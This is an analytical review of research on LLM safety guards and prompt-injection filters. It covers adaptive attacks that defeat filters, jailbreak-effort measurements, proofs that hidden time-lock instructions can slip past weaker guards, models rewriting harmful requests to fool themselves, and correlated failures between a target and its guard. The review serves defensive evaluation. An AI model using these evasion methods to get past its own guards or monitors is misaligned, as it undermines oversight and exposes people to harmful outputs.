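PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as it did without a guard. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave almost no protection. With GPT-5 Mini as the target, adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with or without it. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a guard, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the unguarded model safe. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness, but their figures show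 this for only three of the four.

The twelve defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Llama Guard or OpenAI's guards, so the results provide little direct evidence about large classifiers that also read the target's answer. Prompt injection may also be harder to filter than requests for weapons instructions. A guard against those requests can at least check for the subject, while a planted instruction can be for something ordinary, such as sending an email, that is harmful only because the user didn't want it. But Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, so an operator can't assume that adding more guards of the same sort will help.

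More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. People and the automated attacker both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

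Individual tries often failed, which these collective results don't show. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. In some other challenges, people succeeded more often against the defended model. For one target, the rate was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The guard can hardly have helped the attackers. More likely, different people tried the two versions, or practice on one helped with the other.

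### Making attacks expensive

Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's effort because they wanted to know whether an attacker could defeat each defence, not how hard it would be. A company that runs a guard may only aim to make attacks slow, costly and easy to notice. It can suspend accounts that set off many alarms and repair the guard after each successful attack. It can also hide the guard's confidence score, which the automated attacker in these tests received after every try. If only one try in 250 works, the company has many chances to notice the attacker.

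Nasr and colleagues, who are sceptical of such guards, accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They note that cryptography also relies on attacks needing too much computation to be practical. But breaking good cryptography would take more than any current technology can supply, and they would not trust a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can defeat in a day.

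The strength of this reply depends on how much effort an attack takes. The reply is weak for the small filters, because an attacker needs a median of only 21 to 46 tries. It is much stronger for Anthropic's final system, where paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The two tests had different goals and gave attackers different feedback, but those differences wouldn't easily explain so large a gap.

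The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how much effort an attack takes by timing its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers systems released up to October 2025, states that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so defenders can't count on a jailbreak making a model's answers much less accurate.

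The effort needed to bypass safeguards had risen, however. For one leading system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, doing the same took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure compares only two systems, which AISI does not name, so it may not reflect a general trend.

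AISI calls the progress uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even the best-protected systems were often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. Safeguards on models with public weights were especially weak, because anyone can remove the refusal training or switch off an added guard. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort the developer put into safeguards.

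Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard an attack is. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the experts' work, the times measured in 2025 overstate the effort an attack takes now.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each provided such help for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts. A sceptic would add that those two models withstood only these particular testers. Still, the result shows that a guard can make a large practical difference, at least until the attacker switches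 to a less protected model.

AISI expects safeguards to delay misuse, not to prevent all of it. The cost of building a model of a given ability usually falls over time, so badly protected models eventually match the abilities of well-protected ones. Strong guards on the most capable systems give governments and others time to prepare before that happens.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

An operator choosing a guard often has only its score on public benchmarks to go by. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models in November 2025 to see how well such scores predict performance on new attacks. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Each guard had to block harmful prompts and allow harmless ones.

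Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of WildGuard, which judged answers in Self-RedTeam's training, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at catching harm in both. Readers can work out the results for the harmful prompts alone from the published figures.

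| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new prompts, catching about a third of the harmful ones, compared with nine in ten from the public collections. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young treats the drop as a weakness of every guard, but the evidence is strongest for guards that did well on familiar attacks.

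One possible explanation is that Qwen3Guard's training data included some of the public prompts, so the benchmark partly tested memorization, though Young says he can't prove this. The guard may instead have learned what published jailbreaks usually look like, which would help it catch other prompts in that style but not harmful requests in ordinary language. Training on familiar attacks can also teach a model to refuse harmless prompts written like attacks, as happened with the self-play Llama model.

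The new prompts may also have been harder. Young wrote them for the study in styles he expected to succeed, and at least one published example is a question a trainee in computer security might ask innocently. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall but large enough to make the ranking of the guards on new prompts unreliable.

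Young recommends judging guards by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 did best on that measure, with accuracy falling from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a guard that is right about half the time is not much use, and Granite Guardian also blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts. An operator would do better to look at how much new harm a guard catches and how many harmless requests it blocks.

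Granite Guardian 3.2 also wrote a long reply to the prompt instead of a verdict in 11.1% of cases, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did the same in 13.6%. Some replies contained the harmful material the guards were supposed to block. Young suspects that the guards had reverted to the behaviour of the general-purpose chat models they were built from. If so, a guard can keep a weakness of its original model even after training for a different job.

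### Why a weaker guard can't catch everything

Tests cannot show whether a better guard might one day catch every attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question with a proof that rests on four premises.

1. The target is powerful but untrusted, and some prompts make it give harmful answers.
2. Innocent prompts are numerous and varied, and the guard must let nearly all of them through. This excludes a guard that blocks everything.
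3. The guard runs much faster than the target. Its developer may have tried prompts on the target during training, but the guard has no access to the target's weights.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that their author can set quickly but that take anybody else a long and predictable amount of computation to solve.

In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the author multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number r. The solver has to square r, keep only the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this t times. The solution is

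r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a solver without the two primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The author knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As a toy example, let n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 2 and t = 5. The solver gets 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. The author instead divides the exponent, 2⁵ = 32, by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24 and keeps the remainder, 8. Then 2⁸ = 256, which also leaves 11 when divided by 35. The shortcut saves little work here, but a great deal when t is in the billions.

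In the proof, the attacker uses a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that no fast program can tell from an innocent one. The target model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the guard doesn't, so it must either let the prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

The theorem states that such an attacker and such a target can exist, not that every target is vulnerable in this way. The proof needs a target built to look for locked instructions in ordinary text and carry them out. Ball and colleagues admit this is contrived, but argue that security flaws have often seemed contrived until somebody used them. For example, experts had regarded a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle money automatically) as a theoretical curiosity before a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

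The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a light filter can make an arbitrary, untrusted model safe, but it gives no rate for ordinary models, so it is little help in estimating how many attacks a real filter will miss. More computing power also doesn't always make a better guard in practice. In Young's test, the version of Google's ShieldGemma with 2 billion weights was right 62.4% of the time, while the 9-billion version was right only 54.7% of the time.

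### Limits that apply to stronger guards

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make two arguments that do not depend on the guard's speed. One concerns computer programs, which language models can write. According to Rice's theorem, no general procedure can always decide correctly whether a program will behave in a given way, so no guard could identify every harmful program. The theorem applies to idealized machines with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but antivirus companies face a practical version of the same problem because people who write malicious software try to hide what it does.

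The other argument is about the target's answers. Suppose that the target can make any reversible change to the form of its answer, that a harmful text stays harmful if the reader can reverse the change, and that the guard doesn't know which changes the reader can reverse. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a harmful one in another form, so the guard would have to block every answer if it must never pass a harmful one, and allow every answer otherwise.

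In this proof, any answer that could hide something harmful counts as harmful. A key that turned an arbitrary weather forecast into a weapons recipe would already have to contain most of the recipe, so its owner would have little need for the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers are more limited than the proof assumes, because they usually don't know in advance what the model will write or what the guard permits. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions.

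These researchers advise treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. A guard that judges each text separately can't tell what a user will make by combining several permitted texts, but somebody monitoring the account might. An operator could get a firm guarantee by allowing only texts approved in advance, but the model would then be far less useful. Operators make a similar reply to Nasr and colleagues, since they also accept that some attacks will get through.

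Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't apply to a guard as powerful as its target, because such a guard has time to solve the puzzle. Two of their other theorems do cover such guards, but only if the target works with the attacker and holds a secret key that the guard lacks. A self-guard runs on the target's own weights, so it would have the key too. These proofs therefore don't rule out a self-guard, but even with the key, the model might still obey the hidden instruction instead of reporting it.

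Another theorem covers guards that read the answer, even if they have more computing power than the target. It assumes that the harm appears only in what happens afterwards, not in the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. But jailbreaks mostly seek information that somebody can read and use, and a capable guard can usually read it too. Ball and colleagues also note that a guard on answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

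They also question the purpose of a guard as powerful as its target. If the guard is trustworthy, the operator could use it in place of the target, and if it isn't, it needs a guard of its own. This is a serious problem when nobody trusts the target at all. It matters less for a chatbot that behaves well except on unusual prompts, because a guard with the same weights may correctly judge an answer that the chatbot should not have written.

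A guard much weaker than its target may pass a harmful prompt because it can't work out what the prompt means. AISI warns that this can happen in practice when an attacker and a capable model communicate in a form that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. A guard that is a copy of the target can understand whatever the target can, but wording that misleads one may also mislead the other. Making a guard more capable helps it understand prompts but doesn't prevent these shared errors. It may even make them more likely, since the easiest way to get a more capable guard is often to use the target itself or a closely related model.

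## Does a model share blind spots with its own guard?

People who suspect that a model and its guard share blind spots make two claims. One is that a model is especially easy to fool with prompts it wrote itself. The other is that a target and a related guard tend to fail on the same prompts, whoever wrote them. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model might be no better at attacking itself than other models, yet still share most of its weaknesses with a guard built from the same weights.

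### Models that received their own rewrites

In *Self-HarmLLM*, Kim and colleagues tested 110 harmful requests, ten from each of 11 subjects, on three models: GPT-3.5-turbo, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. One session of each model rewrote every request to disguise it, and a new session of the same model responded to the rewrite. The rewriting session received instructions, either alone or with examples.

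People first judged whether a rewrite had kept the harmful purpose and hidden it well enough that a guard might miss it. If it had, they judged whether the answer was harmful. The table gives the share of all 110 requests that ended in a harmful answer.

| Model | Direct request | Rewrite, instructions only | Rewrite, with examples | Rewrite with examples, graded automatically |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
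| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.5% | 20.9% | 32.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek distilled model | 43.6% | 33.6% | 40.9% | 98.2% |

Rewriting requests raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 36 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 2 to 17 for Llama 3. It did not help against the DeepSeek model, which gave harmful answers to 48 direct requests and 45 rewritten ones. The paper's headline success rate of "up to 41%" is the DeepSeek result, so it mostly reflects weak refusal training. The comparison is slightly biased against rewriting, because an inadequate rewrite counted as a failure whatever the model answered, and 38 of the DeepSeek model's 110 rewrites were inadequate.

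The automatic grader counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, but the models had often refused in other words or answered harmlessly. Averaged over the six rewriting conditions, its success rate was 52 percentage points higher than the rate people found. It reported a 98.2% success rate even for direct requests to the DeepSeek model. Zhao and colleagues also searched for stock phrases, so their success rates may be too high as well.

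The three models did about equally badly once a rewrite had passed the first step. Harmful answers followed 36 of 51 accepted rewrites (71%) for GPT-3.5-turbo, 17 of 24 (71%) for Llama 3 and 45 of 72 (63%) for the DeepSeek model. Llama 3 had the lowest total mainly because it wrote so few usable rewrites, rather than because it was good at recognizing attacks. It would lose that protection if somebody else wrote the prompts.

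It is also unclear how harmful some of the accepted rewrites were. At least one published example could equally have come from someone trying to protect the potential victims, so blocking it would arguably have been a false positive.

The experiment's main gap is that each model received only its own rewrites. GPT-3.5-turbo might have answered Llama 3's rewrites just as often, in which case its failures had nothing to do with who wrote them. Kim and colleagues also never asked a session to screen the rewrites, so they tested refusal training rather than a self-guard. They call the study "toy-level" and tried each request only once. The models were already old when the paper appeared in October 2025, and GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023.

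### Self-generated and cross-model attacks side by side

*Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (Perel, 2025) compares attacks that models write against themselves with attacks they write against each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini each wrote both kinds, following instructions that differed only in the name of the target. Of the 160 attacks in each group, 57 (35.6%) succeeded.

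The study is small but well designed. Each model wrote half of the attacks in each group and was the target of half, so a skilled attacker or a weak target would raise both rates alike. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of matching the attacker with the target, and Perel found no such effect on average. The paper's results do not support its abstract's description of cross-model attacks as "particularly effective".

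However, 160 trials per group can't establish that the two rates are really equal. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.356 × 0.644 / 160) ≈ 0.054

which gives a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points either way. The results are therefore compatible with self-generated attacks succeeding 41% of the time and cross-model attacks 31%, or the reverse. A quarter of the trials were also plain requests that almost never succeeded, and these tell us little about who writes the better disguise. Without them the margin is closer to 13 points. To detect a true difference of 5 points reliably, an experimenter would need roughly 1,400 attacks of each kind.

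Perel tested four kinds of prompt and found that self-generated attacks did better on two of them, which he takes as a sign that a model is most familiar with its own language. Since the overall rates were equal, cross-model attacks must have done better on at least one of the other two. With only 40 trials of each kind per group, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

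A larger study also contains a matched pair, though it wasn't designed to isolate one. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. They report an overall success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced an answer with the highest harm score, not the success rate of any one attacker.

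Only one of the four attackers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also a target. The 2025 preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver charts each pairing and reports high harm scores when Gemini attacked itself. But it also reports high scores when Gemini was attacked by DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, which come from other companies. Gemini was evidently an easy target for several attackers, and a single case of a model attacking itself can't show whether Gemini had a special advantage against itself.

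Being related to a vulnerable target did not make up for an attacker's lack of skill. Qwen3 235B attacked poorly because it often revealed its plan or confused its role with the defender's. Its average peak harm score rarely exceeded 2 out of 5 against any target, including its smaller relative, Qwen3 30B, which was an easy target for other attackers. DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest target, but when Hagendorff and colleagues tried it as an attacker on a smaller set of requests, only 4 of 900 answers reached the highest harm score. The number of answers implies that all nine targets took part, so DeepSeek-V3 presumably attacked itself too, with little success.

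When DeepSeek-R1 acted as the attacker and obtained a harmful answer, it often noticed that a jailbreak had occurred, raised ethical objections and withdrew. It had known the purpose of the conversation from the start, which fits the earlier explanation that a model misses its own attacks because it lacks that information.

### The attacker's ability

If attacks succeed mainly because the attacker is capable, a model's attacks will work on itself for the same reason they work on similar models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Because models trained to refuse often won't write attacks, they first removed the refusal training from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful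 examples. The targets kept their usual training.

Each attacker used up to four automated methods on 50 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if at least one of up to 25 tries produced a harmful answer. The researchers then took the best method for each pair and related its success to the gap between the two models' scores:

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

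Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50% and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. These values give the following predictions.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% |

A model that attacks itself has a gap of about zero, because removing the refusal training changed MMLU-Pro scores by no more than 4 points. The formula has no term for whether the two models are related, so it predicts a success rate of about 31% both for a self-generated attack and for an attack by any other model of equal ability. If self-generated attacks had a special advantage, same-model pairs would lie above the curve. Panfilov and colleagues examined the effects of the attacker's abilities, the judge and the attack method, but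 not the effect of the two models being related.

The formula suggests another reason to worry about self-generated attacks. A fixed attacker, whether a person or an older model, falls behind as targets improve. A model that attacks itself is always as capable as its target, so the gap never widens. In practice, the attacker's refusal training can still hinder its attacks, as it did when Llama attacked itself in Self-RedTeam's training. Users of a private model can't remove that training the way these researchers did with open models.

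Capability is only a rough guide to how well a target resists. Among targets, it explained 83% of the variation in the worst attack success rate, but only after Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted. The researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains this. Their curve fitted to Qwen targets came close to the results for newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. AISI, by contrast, found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Both results may be right, because the strongest attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments scored only 62% on MMLU-Pro, while AISI's experts can invent new attacks when old ones fail.

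These studies provide no good evidence that a prompt is harder for a model to resist because that model wrote it, but they do not rule out a modest effect.

### The chance that both layers fail

The other claim concerns any attack, whoever wrote it. If a target answers 10% of attacks and its guard misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect 1% to get through. This is correct only if the failures are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that receive the same prompt:

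P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so with a correlation of 0.5 the probability that both layers fail is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Each layer's failure rate | Unrelated failures | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical failures |
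|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 1% |

The second row shows that correlation raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when both layers rarely fail. If each layer fails only once in 100 attacks, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about 11 times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently.

In the earlier invented example of 200 attacks, both layers failed together twice as often as they would have if their failures were unrelated, yet the correlation is only about 0.29. The maximum possible correlation was about 0.87, because two layers with different failure rates can't fail on exactly the same prompts. Two pairs of layers with the same correlation may therefore differ considerably in how close their overlap is to its maximum.

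A second layer still helps unless it misses everything that gets past the first. Even at a correlation of 0.5, adding the guard nearly halves the 10% failure rate. HiddenLayer's objection to using a model to guard the same kind of model amounts to claiming that this correlation is high. Testing that claim requires counting how often both layers fail on the same prompt, across many prompts.

### Mistakes that models have in common

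The best measurements of shared errors come from ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question had one right and three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

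Related models agreed more often. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher between models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher between models from the same company, with other differences held constant. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so in 99.87% of such cases. An operator who buys a target and a guard from different suppliers therefore can't be certain that they are different models.

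More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each answer. This complicates fixing a weak guard by replacing it with a stronger model, because the replacement may agree with the target more often when both are wrong.

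Both papers found related problems when one model judges another. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' tests, a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. A self-guard might similarly pass a harmful answer if both it and the target misunderstood the request.

However, these percentages can't go into the joint-failure formula. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the formula uses how often both are wrong. A guard usually has only two possible verdicts, so two guards that both fail to flag a harmful prompt have necessarily made the same mistake. Their agreement would be 100% even if their failures were unrelated.

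A test on job applications is closer to what a guard does, because the models had to make judgments instead of choosing among fixed answers. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and people rated a sample of the same pairs. For models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual one would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

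### Whether related models fall to the same jailbreaks

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also fail together on harmful prompts, which questions about history or chemistry don't show. They used 150 small models whose training history they knew exactly. Three base models had learned from each of 25 collections of training text, with different random seeds setting the starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples.

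Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt, then compared these rates between models, correcting for the randomness of the samples. The average correlations were:

| What the two models have in common | Correlation of their failures to refuse |
|---|---:|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but different base models | 0.811 |
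| Neither the base model nor the training text | 0.779 |

Two models with the same base model break on nearly the same prompts, even after separate safety training. Retraining the base model on the same text with a new seed makes them noticeably different, and changing the text as well adds only a little more difference. The order was the same for all 25 collections, and the gap between the top two rows also appeared in smaller models and with different safety data.

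The correlation of 0.779 is high for models with no common ancestor, but much of it comes from prompts that nearly every model refuses or nearly every model answers. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with known requests, and subtracted each jailbreak's general strength and each request's general difficulty. The gap between models with the same base and models with only the same training text then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Related models therefore share particular weaknesses, as well as the general tendency to fall for strong attacks.

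An attacker can still exploit the weaknesses that models share. The most effective tenth of prompts against one model worked only about 7% less often against a model with a different seed, and 8% less often against one with both a different seed and different training text. The best of 91 jailbreaks was less consistent, staying the same for 67% of pairs with the same base model but only 27% of pairs with different seeds.

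These results suggest that the measured overlap in ordinary mistakes carries over to harmful prompts, and that sharing a base model increases it. They also suggest that an operator who wants a guard with different weaknesses should choose one with a different base model, because a Llama guard fine-tuned from the target's own base may inherit that base's weaknesses.

The numbers may not apply directly to guards. Chang and colleagues compared models that had to refuse harmful requests, but a guard learns to classify them, and this extra training may give it different weaknesses. The largest models in the new study had about 1 billion weights, roughly an eighth as many as Llama Guard 3. The study also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, so some of the answers it counted may have been harmless.

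The 0.984 figure also can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it is a correlation between success rates over many tries. Individual failures are less closely correlated because chance affects each try. For example, if two copies of a model each answer a given prompt half the time, both will answer it on the same try only about a quarter of the time.

### Seven safeguards around one target

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure the overlap between actual safeguards. They fitted Vicuna with seven, including a separate 8-billion-weight guard, two probes on Vicuna's activations and a filter for unusual text. They then attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, using an attack that adapted to that safeguard.

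They first distinguish three meanings of "failing on the same inputs." An attacker may get the same harmful request past two safeguards by using a different prompt for each. A single prompt may get past both. Or the attacker may get through the complete system, in which one safeguard can change what the next one receives. The joint-failure formula applies only when both safeguards receive the same prompt. A guard and target may both be vulnerable to every harmful request even if no single prompt defeats both.

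The safeguards often failed on the same harmful requests, but the researchers could not attribute this overlap to the safeguards themselves. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. To see how much overlap this causes, the researchers ran the same attack twice on Vicuna with no safeguard. The two runs succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 5 of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, which was far too little to distinguish from chance. Among the pairs that did not include the 8-billion-weight guard, 71% of the association disappeared when the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the requests.

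This result does not mean that the safeguards fail independently, because the estimates were imprecise and four of the seven safeguards let the target's own answer through for almost every attack prompt, leaving little protection to compare. When Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the complete system's attack success rate from the separate results, the actual rate was higher in every comparison precise enough to tell the two apart. An operator who tests layers one at a time and multiplies the results will probably overestimate the protection.

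A guard inside the target can fail along with it, as one of the probes did. On ordinary prompts, the probe gave the harmful prompt a higher score in 93% of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. But it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the automated attack had checked them against the probe's score and moved their scores into the range for harmless prompts. Anthropic's probe did much better alongside an outside classifier, but its attackers could not check their prompts against the probe's score.

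The separate guard was the only safeguard that stopped most attempts at the main attack, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the same guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth as much searching. How well a guard covers its target's weaknesses depends partly on the attacker, so a correlation measured with one kind of attack may be much too low for another.

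## What stricter guards cost ordinary users

An operator whose guard misses too many attacks can lower the score at which it blocks requests, but if the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, this also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose most chemistry homework scores below 0.3 and most requests for weapons instructions score above 0.7, but a few of each fall in between. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 blocks the remaining weapons requests, but also the homework questions in between. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better guard, one whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap less.

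### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. On average, blocking does less damage than answering if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or equivalently if p > F / (F + M). If answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing 1,000 harmless ones, the operator should block any request that is more than about 0.1% likely to be harmful. Of the requests that only just qualify, about 999 in 1,000 are harmless. An operator could defend that setting for nerve gas, but hardly for complaints about a late parcel.

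This rule works only if a guard's scores are real probabilities, and they may not be. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guards and found no clear evidence that scores from models such as Llama Guard are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are actually harmful. In practice, operators have to try thresholds on examples and hope that their users' requests are similar.

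When an attacker has a model rewrite a harmful request until it looks harmless, the overlap between harmful and honest requests grows. In the extreme case, a fraudster and a bank's fraud investigator send the same words, and a guard that reads only the prompt must refuse both or neither. If 10,000 honest people send those words for every attacker who does, then by the rule above the guard should refuse them only if answering the attacker would be more than 10,000 times as bad as refusing an honest user.

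Self-generated attacks make this problem more common because the attacker needs neither writing skill nor a second model. The target model rewrites the harmful request in wording it has learned to associate with harmless ones, and a guard built from the same model has learned the same associations. A guard strict enough to catch these rewrites also blocks the honest questions they imitate.

Disguising a request may also leave the attacker with little of use, because if the target takes the rewritten request at face value, it gives the answer an honest person would have received. A guard that also reads the answer can therefore allow or block both the honest request and its disguised twin, depending on whether the answer is harmful. Reading the answer doesn't help when the investigator needs information that would be dangerous in the fraudster's hands.

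### A perfect ranking that misses most attacks

Researchers often sum up a guard in one number, the AUC, which is the probability that the guard scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing guards because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but an operator has to pick a threshold to use a guard.

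In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) show how misleading the number can be. They tested the prompt injection detectors PromptGuard, the small filter that Nasr and colleagues also attacked, and Attention Tracker, which uses a model's internal attention patterns. The clean texts came from ordinary language tasks and MMLU questions.

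| Detector | Test set | AUC | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention Tracker | Language tasks | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU questions | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Language tasks | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | MMLU questions | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |

Attention Tracker ranked the texts almost perfectly in both tests, yet missed more than two thirds of the attacks in one of them. This can happen if the threshold is in the wrong place. If all clean texts scored below 0.2 and all attacks between 0.3 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.25 would separate them perfectly, but one of 0.7 would miss most of the attacks. An operator could correct the threshold after seeing labelled attacks of the new kind, but a guard has to work before anybody has collected them.

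PromptGuard missed no attacks, but it flagged about 620 of the 700 clean texts from language tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, however, it barely reduced the number of office tasks an agent completed. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, and the texts certainly differed, so a false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may be useless for predicting the rate on another.

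Attention Tracker's protection, which had seemed to have no downside for users, also broke down when Jia and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. It missed at least 66% of the attacks on the language tasks and all of them on the MMLU questions. The tests had only 50 and 25 cases, but the change is too large to be chance. Once attacks score in the same range as clean texts, no threshold can catch them without also flagging clean texts.

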